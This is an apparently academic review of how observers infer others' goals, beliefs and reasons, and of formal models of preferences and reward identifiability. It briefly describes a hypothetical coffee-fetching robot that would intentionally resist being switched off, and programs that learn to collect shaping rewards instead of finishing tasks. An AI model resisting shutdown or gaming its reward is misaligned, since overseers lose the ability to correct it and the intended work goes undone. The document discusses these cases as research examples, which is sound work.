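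The cue model's result for beliefs is harder to dismiss, because it almost exactly matches the full model's. But the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it captured a rough division between scenes but few of the gradations. It also needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, whereas the full model used the same principles in both. The scores for the hidden carts are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.83 for the cue model.

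The 73 scenes behind the 0.91 for desires are also less varied than their number suggests, because they fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had no detectable relation to people's ratings, though its predictions about beliefs did somewhat better.

People can also infer mental states without seeing the action, for example when they find a door open and conclude that someone left in a hurry. The model in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* first reconstructs what the person probably did, and it fits participants' judgements better than a simple cue-based model.

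### Helping and hindering

Some goals depend on what someone else wants. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults films of two characters, one large and one small, in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large character could push the small one, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also move a boulder. Participants saw each scenario at four lengths, making 96 films. After each film, they chose the large character's goal from four options: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the small character or hindering it.

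The inverse-planning model ties the large character's reward to the small one's, as in the film of the robot and the cheese, so the same goal can lead to quite different movements. To help the small character, the large one might push it towards the flower, clear a boulder out of its way or step aside for it. The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the characters, again with weights fitted to people's answers.

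Overall the two models had similar correlations, 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was better at predicting when people would choose the flower (0.85 against 0.79) or the tree (0.90 against 0.77). But it was poor at telling helping from hindering (0.44 against 0.73), and often gave those two goals roughly equal odds when people were confident of one of them.

The cue model also transferred badly to new situations. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with human judgements fell to 0.42. A value-learning system that has only learned which movements usually go with helping may similarly fail to recognise help in an unfamiliar form.

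In one scenario, people's judgements differed from the inverse-planning model's. The large character pushes the small one a single step towards the flower, then goes to the tree. Participants took this as strong evidence of helping, but it did not count as strong evidence in the model because the small character was nearly there already and the push was hardly worth the effort. People often give help that makes little difference, and the model does not explain this well.

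The experiment also did not cover why the large character would want to help. The character might be kind, or it might expect a favour in return, but participants could give no deeper answer than "help".

### Statements about belief

People usually describe beliefs in sentences rather than as probabilities. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to judge statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The player was trying to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors, and the keys might be hidden in boxes. Participants couldn't see inside the boxes but knew that the player could. Each person saw nine of the 18 scenarios, selected the gems the player was probably after, and rated two statements about the player's beliefs.

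In one scenario, the player picks up a red key, which is useful only for reaching the circular gem. She also needs a blue key to get there, but she walks straight past box 1. Participants concluded that she wanted the circular gem and didn't believe that box 1 held a blue key. They inferred both her goal and a belief that links her actions to it.

The model's correlation with participants' judgements was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model, which assumed that the player always moves physically closer to her goal, had a correlation of only 0.17 for goals. It couldn't account for a player who walks away from a gem to fetch the key to it.

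Ying and colleagues had to depart from the usual Bayesian calculation to reach a correlation of 0.92 for beliefs. Suppose exactly one of three boxes holds a red key, and each is equally likely. Before the player moves, the statement that she believes there is a red key in box 1 or box 2 has a two-thirds chance of being true, because it covers two of the three possibilities. Participants seemed to ignore this higher starting probability, and rated a statement highly only when the player's actions supported it. The model matched their ratings better when every statement started at 50%. With the ordinary starting probabilities, its correlation was 0.86.

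These results don't extend to false beliefs. The player always knew what was in the boxes, so what she believed was always true.

### What people value in an outcome

The studies so far are about what an agent is trying to reach or what it believes. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, come closer to examining the properties that make someone prefer one outcome to another. They used a game in which one player, the chooser, picks between two ways of giving points to herself and another player. The chooser might care about her own points, the other player's points or the difference between the two.

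In the first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters make choices and predicted what each would do next. The selfish character cared only about its own points. The utilitarian one cared equally about both players' points, the competitive one wanted the other player to lose, and the masochistic one wanted to lose points itself.

A single choice rarely identified the character. The utilitarian, selfish and competitive characters all accepted an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 fewer. If the option gave them 2 more and the other player 4 fewer, the utilitarian refused it, while the selfish and competitive characters still accepted it. Only the competitive character and the masochist would accept an option that gave them 2 fewer points and the other player 4 fewer.

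Stanley and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who estimates how much weight a character puts on each player's points and revises the estimate after every choice. They scored the model on how badly it predicted participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. It scored 5,811, compared with 12,058 for a model that used only the latest choice and 10,684 for one that never learned from the choices. The researchers also tried over 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types, and the best scored about 8,470. People seem to place others on a scale from selfish to generous rather than in categories. Stanley and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Jern, Lucas and Kemp as earlier evidence for such graded inference.

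However, the participants only predicted choices and never named a motive. The weights are the model's explanation of those predictions. Someone who had noticed only that a character "usually takes points off the other player" might have made much the same predictions without thinking about what the character valued.

### Do people really infer reasons this way?

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which explanations people could give. They marked the goals, listed the trucks or offered a choice of four answers. The unmarked square in the third maze experiment is a partial exception, but participants still chose between two routes the researchers had drawn. None of the studies asked participants to explain the agent's actions in their own words. The results therefore support the models as accounts of how people weigh a given set of explanations, but they don't show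 how people come up with those explanations.

People may infer some goals without thinking about the agent's mind. Baker and colleagues review studies in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take an efficient route to its goal. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could infer the third. György Gergely and colleagues, who ran some of these studies, proposed that infants do this without attributing beliefs or desires. The 2009 maze models formalise the same scheme, so their success shows only that people link actions to goals. The experiments with false beliefs are better evidence that people also imagine what the agent is thinking.

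Habit is another possible explanation, and none of the rival models in these experiments includes it. An alien that always passes through the same square might have an errand there, or it might be used to going that way. Participants would predict the same route whichever they believed. Miriam's October visits to the clinic pose the same problem, and an observer who considers only plans will always attribute a purpose to a routine.

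People may also be unable to do all the planning that the models assume. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) describe a robot that has to collect three parts to make a key for either an orange or a green door. It takes a longer route than it would need to collect the parts if it wanted the orange door, so full inverse planning infers that it wants the green one. Nakahashi and Yamada think that many people would answer orange, because they consider only a few plans that come easily to mind and miss the shorter route.

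In one study, 47 adults in Japan watched an agent collect coloured shapes and judged which of four objects it was building. The correlation with their average ratings was 0.77 for a full inverse-planning model and 0.92 for a version biased towards predictable plans. The full model did worse when the agent still had several parts to collect and so had many ways to finish.

Nakahashi and Yamada chose scenes on which the two models would disagree, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday situations. Average judgements also hide how much participants differed. Full inverse planning had a mean correlation of only 0.51 with individual participants' judgements, while the biased model reached 0.74 when the researchers adjusted the strength of its bias for each person. The biased model fitted most participants better, though a few seemed to reason as full inverse planning predicts.

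### Are the observers right?

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the agent's actual goals or beliefs, which is easiest if they invent them. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) varied whether an agent wanted, expected and caused an outcome, then asked people to infer its mental state from its emotional reactions. Participants correctly inferred what the agent wanted throughout. Ying and colleagues also knew which gem the player was after and paid participants a bonus for identifying it, but their correlations compare participants' answers with the model's, not with the correct one.

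Simulations can test whether inverse planning is accurate. Stanley and colleagues set the altruism levels of artificial choosers and had artificial observers estimate those levels from the choosers' behaviour. After 24 rounds, the correlation between the estimates and the true levels was 0.89. For the most erratic choosers, it was between 0.80 and 0.84. Inverse planning can therefore recover values from behaviour when the chooser follows the equation that the observer assumes, though this result doesn't show how well the equation describes people.

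A model can also match human observers better by being less accurate. With the two doors, a robot that plans efficiently is more likely to want the green one, so a model that copies the people who say orange gets the robot's goal wrong. In the game with the four computer characters, Stanley and colleagues included a model that was given the types of character and how common each was from the start. This should have made it excellent at predicting the characters, but it predicted the participants worse than random guessing, with a score of 17,381. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fitted the successful model's starting beliefs to each participant but kept this model's fixed. Still, a system that has to learn what someone values should aim to be right about that person, even where most onlookers would be wrong.

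Baker and colleagues suggest that human observers are most likely to be right about simple movements, such as walking to get food, because people plan these well and expect others to do the same. Observers may go wrong when they also expect good planning in decisions that people make badly.

The second experiment by Stanley and colleagues offers a limited check with real people as both choosers and predictors. In it, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. The researchers used the choices to estimate what the choosers valued. They also estimated what the predictors expected others to value before seeing any of their choices.

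| What the chooser might care about | Average weight from choices | Average weight that predictors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Her own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| The other player's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Not having fewer points than the other player | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Not having more points than the other player | 0.26 | −0.04 |

The two columns come from separate fits with different amounts of noise, so the order of the weights is more informative than their exact sizes. The predictors were right that people care most about their own points. But they expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, while the choosers' behaviour suggested that they minded being ahead more.

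This compares group averages, and it measures what people expected beforehand rather than what they learned by watching a particular player. The choosers' values are also estimates from a model. Stanley and colleagues selected its equation from 526 candidates as the best for the group, but a second equation, which treats the same choices as gains and losses around a middle payoff, fitted 37 of the 73 choosers better. Players also knew that they might meet again, so a chooser who gave up points when she was ahead may have disliked the inequality or hoped that the other player would return the favour.

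## How can the reasons behind a preference be written down formally?

A system can distinguish a dislike of inequality from the hope of a favour in return only if its notation represents the two reasons differently. The usual notation, a utility function, often represents them the same way.

### Why a utility function has no "because"

Suppose Miriam's utility is 30 for being vaccinated and 100 for being free of flu. These numbers show that she values both and which she values more, but, as de Font-Reaulx points out, they don't show that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. Another woman who liked being vaccinated for its own sake could have the same two numbers. If both women learned that they were already immune, Miriam's utility for being vaccinated should fall to zero and the other woman's should stay at 30, but nothing in the utility function distinguishes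 them.

De Font-Reaulx accepts that one existing version of decision theory, Jeffrey–Bolker, can represent the links between a person's values.

Leaving the links out can be harmful. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about how to reach them. They construct a simple example in which even slight mixing leads to severe misalignment, meaning that a program that optimises the mistaken reward function performs badly when judged by the true one.

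Miriam's case shows how a small error of this kind could matter. Suppose she would lose 100 points by catching flu and cares about nothing else. The shot leaves her with a 10% risk, a new pill leaves her with a 2% risk, and she can't have both. The pill is better by 8 points. But if her assistant's reward function includes a bonus of 9 points for being vaccinated, the assistant will book the shot.

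### A network of values

De Font-Reaulx proposes writing a person's values as a causal network. Each node is an outcome, and the arrows represent what the person believes causes what. An outcome *o* has some intrinsic value *r(o)*, which may be zero, plus the value it gets from its effects on other outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The impact of *o* on *x* is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*. With ¬ for "not" and *P* for the person's own probabilities, the simple version is:

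$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]-\big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big]$$

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. In this bad winter, she puts her risk of flu at 10% with the vaccine and 40% without it. The first bracket is −10 and the second is −40, so the vaccine's impact is 30. If being vaccinated has no value for her in itself, its total value is 30, all of it instrumental. If she also dislikes the needle by 2 points, *r* is −2 and the total is 28.

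The network shows where the 30 points come from, so a system can recalculate them when her beliefs change. If she learns that she is immune, both risks become zero and so does the impact. The impact is also zero if she wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing, because the network uses her own estimates of the probabilities.

Reinforcement learning normally uses the Bellman equation instead, which values a state by the total reward a person can expect from then on. For a vaccinated Miriam, that value is −10. A vaccinated woman whose risk was already 10% without the vaccine would also get −10, although the vaccine did nothing for her. Her impact score would be zero, because impact subtracts what would have happened without the vaccine. A planner that compares Miriam's −10 with the −40 she faces without the vaccine still makes the right choice, but it doesn't attribute the 30-point difference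 to the vaccine.

Ordinary conditional probabilities can give the wrong answer in the formula. If clinics mainly vaccinate frail people, learning that a woman has had the flu vaccine is evidence that she is frail, and might even raise the estimate of her flu risk, but that is no reason for her to avoid the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx therefore suggests using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which treats the outcome as set from outside and so rules out inferences back to its causes.

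The simple formula also goes wrong over longer chains. Suppose Miriam will certainly have the shot if she books an appointment and certainly won't if she doesn't. Booking should be worth 30 points, the same as the shot. But the formula scores being vaccinated and not being vaccinated relative to each other, at 30 and −30. It then scores booking as the difference between them, which is 60, and the figure doubles again with every further link. Using the totals of −10 and −40 at the middle step brings it back to 30. The basic idea still holds, but a learner that applied the formula unchanged would greatly overrate actions many steps removed from the goal.

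Each chain in the network ends with only the number *r(o)*. A modeller can add fever and missed work as effects of flu, but eventually reaches something that Miriam minds for its own sake. The network contains no further information about what she dislikes in it.

### Preferences over bundles of properties

Saying that someone became a teacher instead of a banker because she preferred teaching does little to explain her choice. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) aims to explain such choices by the properties a person sees in each option and how she ranks those sets of properties. For example, she might see teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, see banking as a way to make money and support the economic status quo, and rank the first set above the second.

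In this framework, a property belongs to an option *x* in a context *K*. Some properties depend only on the option, such as whether a yoghurt is low in fat. Others depend only on the context, such as whether the shop is playing music. Relational properties depend on both, such as whether this yoghurt is the cheapest on the shelf.

A reasons structure has two parts. The motivational salience function *M* gives the properties that the person cares about in each context. The fundamental preference relation ranks bundles of properties. If *P(x,K)* is the set of all the relevant properties that *x* has in context *K*, the person perceives the option as the part of that set that she cares about:

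$$x_K=P(x,K)\cap M(K)$$

She then chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. *M* can differ between two contexts only if the contexts have different properties. Without this restriction, a modeller could explain any choice that didn't fit the model by saying that the person's concerns had changed.

Dietrich and List's main example is a dinner party where guests choose from a basket of fruit. Bonnie cares only about size and prefers big to medium and medium to small. Polite Pauline first tries not to take the last fruit of its kind, then considers size. The basket holds two small apples and one big banana.

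| Guest | How she sees each apple | How she sees the banana | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | {small} | {big} | The banana |
| Pauline | {small, polite} | {big} | Either apple |

No fixed ranking of the fruits themselves can explain Pauline's choices. If the host adds a second big banana, she can politely take a banana, and she does. She has then either chosen the original banana over the apples or treated it as equally good as the one she took, although she would have passed it over before the second was added. Her choices are consistent with a fixed ranking of properties, with {big, polite} at the top and {small, polite} above {big}.

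Another guest, weak-willed William, chooses as Pauline does unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, because the smell makes him forget his manners. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the original basket, Pauline still takes an apple, but William takes the banana. Politeness has dropped out of the properties he cares about, though his ranking of bundles hasn't changed. Under classical theory, both guests would count as irrational. Dietrich and List can describe Pauline as caring about how an option relates to its context, and William as having concerns that shift with the context.

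Not every pattern of choices fits a reasons structure. Given a list of candidate properties, Dietrich and List state three conditions, or axioms:

1. Within one context, the person treats options with the same properties alike, and is willing to choose all of them or none.
2. If two contexts offer the same bundles of properties, she chooses the same bundles in both.
3. Suppose a bundle is on offer and, for every bundle on offer, there is some context in which she chose the first when the other was available. Then she chooses the first bundle here too, though it may tie with others.

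The third condition implies the second. Dietrich and List prove that a pattern of choices fits some reasons structure exactly when it meets the first and third. If Pauline always took the nearest apple, for example, she would break the first condition, because both apples are small and polite to take. A modeller could still explain her choices by adding "nearest" to the list of properties.

The value of the explanation depends heavily on which properties are listed. If the list includes every property of the form "being this option in this context", any choices will meet the conditions, and the explanation is again no better than "I preferred it". The ordinary theory of preference is a special case in which the only property of an option that matters is being that option. Even with a sensible list, more than one reasons structure may fit the same choices.

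### What makes a property a reason?

Schwarz doubts that a reasons structure explains what a reason is. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the host serves coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. A model in which you care only about cup colour predicts your choice equally well. Dietrich and List could exclude this model by defining the selected properties as your reasons for the preference. But that definition relies on the concept of a reason, so the model can't also explain what a reason is.

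He adds that this definition would make it unclear how attention is relevant. Dietrich and List's treatment of people like William relies on different contexts drawing attention to different properties. Someone may notice the red cup without caring about it.

The objection matters less for value learning than for philosophy, because a system doesn't need an analysis of reasons if it can test for them. In this case the host could swap the cups. If you still take the coffee, the colour wasn't your reason. This test relies on a causal claim about what you would do if the cups were different, and Dietrich and List's definition doesn't contain such a claim.

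### Reasons as outcomes that would change the choice

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds a definition from tests of this kind. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were going to burn anyway. The money is therefore a reason for starting the fire, and the loss of the car is only a side effect.

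Let *a* be the action the agent chose, *a′* an alternative, and *Y* a set of outcomes that *a* would cause. In simplified form, the agent brings about *Y* intentionally if:

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid a',\ Y\text{ fixed as it would be under }a\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. In other words, the agent would have nothing to lose by taking the alternative if it came with the same outcomes guaranteed. The expected utilities depend on the agent's own beliefs. A man who runs over a pedestrian by accident, not knowing that the pedestrian is the uncle he is on his way to kill, does not kill his uncle intentionally.

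The definition uses sets because people often have several reasons. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 points to her and the gift costs her 10. If she were sure to get one benefit whether or not she gave, she would still give for the other two. If she were sure to get any two, she would keep her money. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would stop her giving if both were guaranteed, so all three are reasons. The newsletter the charity sends her is not a reason, because adding it to any set of guaranteed benefits would not change her decision.

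The definition also works when Miriam has all three motives at once. If each is enough to get her to the clinic, removing any one of them changes nothing. But she would stay at home if she could be sure of avoiding flu, satisfying her employer and pleasing her partner without the shot. The smallest set of motives whose removal would keep her at home contains all three, so all three are reasons under the definition.

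Under this definition, an agent can intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee may have to find the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. It does each of these intentionally, since it could skip any step that was going to happen anyway. An outcome that the agent can't influence is never intended, so rain isn't among the reasons for carrying an umbrella. Rain appears in the causal model, where it affects what the umbrella achieves, but only staying dry counts as intended.

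Because an observer often doesn't know the agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent acts differently. They apply it to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it would have seemed so from the training levels alone. An agent that had trained on levels with the coin in different places did change its route.

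The behavioural test gives the same answer as the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from its default only when it gains from it. People often don't behave like that. It can also be difficult to guarantee one outcome without altering something else. For example, Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. But naming the explosive may have helped the model recognise what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, if Miriam's employer promised not to mind whether she had the shot, she might conclude that flu wasn't very dangerous this year.

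### Building a preference from several values

Ward and colleagues take the agent's utility as given in their definition. Tan and colleagues think the utility itself needs explaining, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A modeller could try to represent these values as features of the options, much as Dietrich and List do, and add up a score for each option. Tan and colleagues see merit in this approach but think it is too simple, for two reasons.

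Many of the concepts that guide people, such as honesty, helpfulness, humour and health, are "thick", which means that they describe and evaluate at once. A yoghurt's fat content can be read from the pot, but judging whether an action is helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought it closer. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what the field already knew. A single observable feature can't replace this reasoning.

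Values can also be hard to compare. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a place where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may not see either option as better, or see the two as equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to rank one option above the other or rank them as equal.

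Their alternative is a three-stage model of decisions. In the first stage, evaluation, a separate procedure for each concept scores or ranks the options. In the second, commensuration, another procedure combines these scores and rankings in a way that suits the context, and leaves options unranked where it can't compare them. The third stage is the decision, which uses the resulting ranking even if it is incomplete.

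Suppose Miriam's partner asks whether the shot hurt, and it hurt a lot.

| Her answer | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a lot" | Best | Worst |
| "It's over now" | In between | In between |
| "Not at all" | Worst | Best |

If she puts honesty first, she will say yes. If she rules out lies and then picks the kindest answer left, she will say that it's over now. A utility function could predict her choice by giving that answer the highest score, but it would not contain the rule she followed, so it would be little help in predicting what she would say if every evasive answer were also a lie.

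Tan and colleagues offer this as a framework for describing human decisions, and have not tested it as a whole. They don't think people go through all the stages every time, since they sometimes act out of habit. In principle, a system could run the model backwards to learn a person's concepts from her decisions, as in inverse planning. But Tan and colleagues suspect decisions alone carry too little information about what someone means by "honest". They suggest taking an approximate meaning from language models, which have learned from human text how people use the word, and building it into a more structured model of the person.

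### Learning a value system from behaviour

The easiest way to program the three stages is to give each value its own reward function and combine these functions with weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that does this. The learner separates what a value means in a given domain, called its grounding, from how much a particular person cares about that value.

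The difference shows in the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency (a short journey time) as about sustainability (low fuel use).

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| By the motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and speed matters more to him than sustainability. An observer who saw only the choice might conclude that he put sustainability first.

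The learner first infers the groundings from comparisons of one value at a time, such as which of two journeys is more sustainable and by how much. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the weights from an agent's behaviour. In a simulation of firefighters who balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. They also predicted the firefighters' preferences between random courses of action at least 99% of the time.

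A second simulation used part of Shanghai's road network and added a third value, comfort. The learner reproduced every driver's routes exactly but didn't always recover the right weights. For one driver, the weights were as follows.

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

On these roads, fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together, so the learner wrongly inferred that the driver cared about the environment. The wrong weights still predicted 95% of his preferences between random routes. A system can therefore predict most of a person's choices and still be wrong about the reasons for them.

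The same approach can cover a whole population. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort simulated agents into groups that weight values similarly, while also learning what the values mean. With 15 simulated firefighters who had five value systems, the learned systems matched 96.8% of the agents' preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method, but the program usually found only four groups. With 28 simulated drivers who had 14 value systems, it found between four and six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences.

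Some of the merging is deliberate, because the method favours a few clearly different groups over many similar ones. A person with unusual values may then get someone else's weights. The meanings the program gave to values were also imperfect. In the driving task, its meaning for safety matched 88% of the drivers' comparisons, but its meaning for comfort matched only 75%.

All these agents were simulated, and they actually chose by adding up weighted values. The designers also named the values and assumed that everyone broadly agreed on what each value meant. A weighted sum can't represent someone who refuses to trade any safety for speed, or who can't compare the two.

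### How the representations fit together

No single way of writing reasons down fully covers further ends, valued properties and linking beliefs.

| Representation | Further ends | Valued properties | Linking beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network (de Font-Reaulx) | Yes, as later outcomes in the network | Only if the modeller adds them as outcomes | Yes, as the person's probabilities |
| Reasons structure (Dietrich and List) | No | Yes | No |
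| Causal definition (Ward and colleagues) | Yes | Only if the action brings them about | In the model, but they don't count as reasons |
| Evaluate, commensurate, decide (Tan and colleagues) | Not separately | Yes, including thick concepts | Only within some evaluations, such as helpfulness |
| Weighted values (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues) | No | Yes, with weights | No |

De Font-Reaulx's network can readily represent the rain in Schwarz's umbrella example, which a reasons structure cannot. Rain changes the probability that you will get wet without an umbrella, and therefore the umbrella's impact.

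A system could combine the two by using a ranking of property bundles to supply the intrinsic values in a network. It could then represent that Miriam wants to avoid flu because of the fever, that she thinks the vaccine will help, and that she would rather have a painless spray if it worked equally well. The system would first have to convert the ranking into numbers, because the network adds values together. If Miriam can't compare two of her values, there may be no correct numbers to assign to them.

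## What do choices leave undetermined when the person is rational?

Suppose Miriam can compare all her values, puts exact numbers on them and always acts on them sensibly. Even an observer who knows how she makes decisions, and can watch as many of them as necessary, may be unable to work out what she wants. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. A rational person's reward function usually isn't identifiable from her behaviour, and her reasons are even less so. The uncertainty grows if the observer also has to guess what mistakes she makes, or is wrong about how she decides.

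### Different rewards, same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. The simplest of these gives every state the same reward. It fits any behaviour, because every choice is optimal for a person who is indifferent to all outcomes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule it out, because an indifferent person might happen to act exactly like someone who cares.

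The learner therefore has to assume that the person isn't totally indifferent. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the person's actual choices exceed the alternatives in reward by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the behaviour favours it over the others. Noisy choices remove this particular problem. An indifferent person who followed the Boltzmann formula would go to the clinic half the time, so a record of going 97% of the time would rule out indifference.

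A subtler ambiguity comes from moving rewards around in time. Researchers often give a program extra rewards for partial progress to speed up its training, but the program may then learn to collect these instead of finishing the task. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of extra reward that never changes the best behaviour, and described it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Each step then earns the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it starts from:

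$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount. If a person passes through the states *s*₀ to *sₙ*, the extra rewards add up to:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds an amount for arriving in a state, and the next step subtracts the same amount for leaving it. Only the terms for the first and last states remain. The last state's term approaches zero as *n* grows, or is zero if the process ends in a state with zero potential. That leaves −Φ(*s*₀), which depends on where the person starts and not on what she does. Every plan's total changes by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds whatever the person's actions lead to.

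Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior without further assumptions about the environment.

### Liking the vaccine or fearing flu

In Miriam's original decision, getting the shot loses 2 points and catching flu loses 100. The risk of flu is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without it, and the discount is 0.9. We can assign a potential of −9 to October, −4 to being vaccinated, −10 to being unvaccinated and zero to whatever follows. Shaping with these potentials produces the middle column of numbers below. The last column also replaces the two possible outcomes of each winter with their average.

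| Step | True reward | After shaping | After shaping and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets the shot | −2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vaccinated, catches flu | −100 | −96 | 0 |
| Vaccinated, stays well | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unvaccinated, catches flu | −100 | −90 | 0 |
| Unvaccinated, stays well | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In every column, going to the clinic beats staying at home by 3.4 points, so all three reward functions predict the same choices for any β. Their predictions differ if a test shows that Miriam is immune. Staying at home is then better by 2 points under both the true and the shaped rewards, but going is still better under the rewards in the last column, which are for the vaccination itself.

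The shaped rewards predict Miriam's choices correctly, but anyone who inferred her motives from them would be misled. They give her 3.4 points for getting the shot and 10 for staying well without it, although she values neither for its own sake. A reward function can therefore predict someone's choices perfectly without describing what she cares about.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that many methods tacitly assume a person's choices reflect only immediate rewards. An observer who assumed this about Miriam would arrive at the last column, which is the error that de Font-Reaulx warned about.

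### How much remains ambiguous

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what different kinds of behaviour leave undetermined about the reward function. They group all the reward functions that would produce the same data. No learner can use those data to distinguish between functions in the same group, but this does no harm if those functions all lead to the same result in the intended use.

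If a person always chooses optimally, her behaviour shows only which actions are best in each situation. If Miriam never misses a shot, she may gain 0.1 points or 1,000 points by going. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function with the same best actions fits her behaviour equally well. To construct one, an observer can assign any long-run value to each situation, give the best actions just enough reward to produce that value, and give the other actions any reward too small to produce it.

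A Boltzmann-rational person reveals more, because how often she makes a mistake depends on how much reward she would lose by it. If β is 1 and Miriam goes to the clinic 97% of the time, the margin must be about 3.4 points. Skalse and colleagues prove that when β is known, only two kinds of change to the rewards leave these frequencies the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. The table above combines the two. If the observer doesn't know β, the unit is also undetermined, since halving all the rewards and doubling β gives the same frequencies.

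Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined in a similar model of noisy choice, where rewards depend only on the state and the action. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The action frequencies in each state must add up to one, so the behaviour supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* numbers free, one for each state. The observer can assign any long-run value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then fit the behaviour.

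Whether this matters depends on the purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes copying a person's behaviour, which doesn't require knowing her true motives, from understanding her, which does.

An assistant that only has to choose as Miriam would can still choose badly when the world changes. If Miriam is vaccinated, she loses 4 points on average over the winter, because she has a 4% chance of catching flu and losing 100. A reward function that gave her 2,300 points for catching flu after the vaccine and took away 100 for staying well would also average −4. If a better vaccine cut the risk to 2%, her true average would improve to −2, but the average under the alternative would fall to −52. Skalse and colleagues prove that the new average could be any number wherever the transition probabilities have changed.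 Their result requires that the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads.

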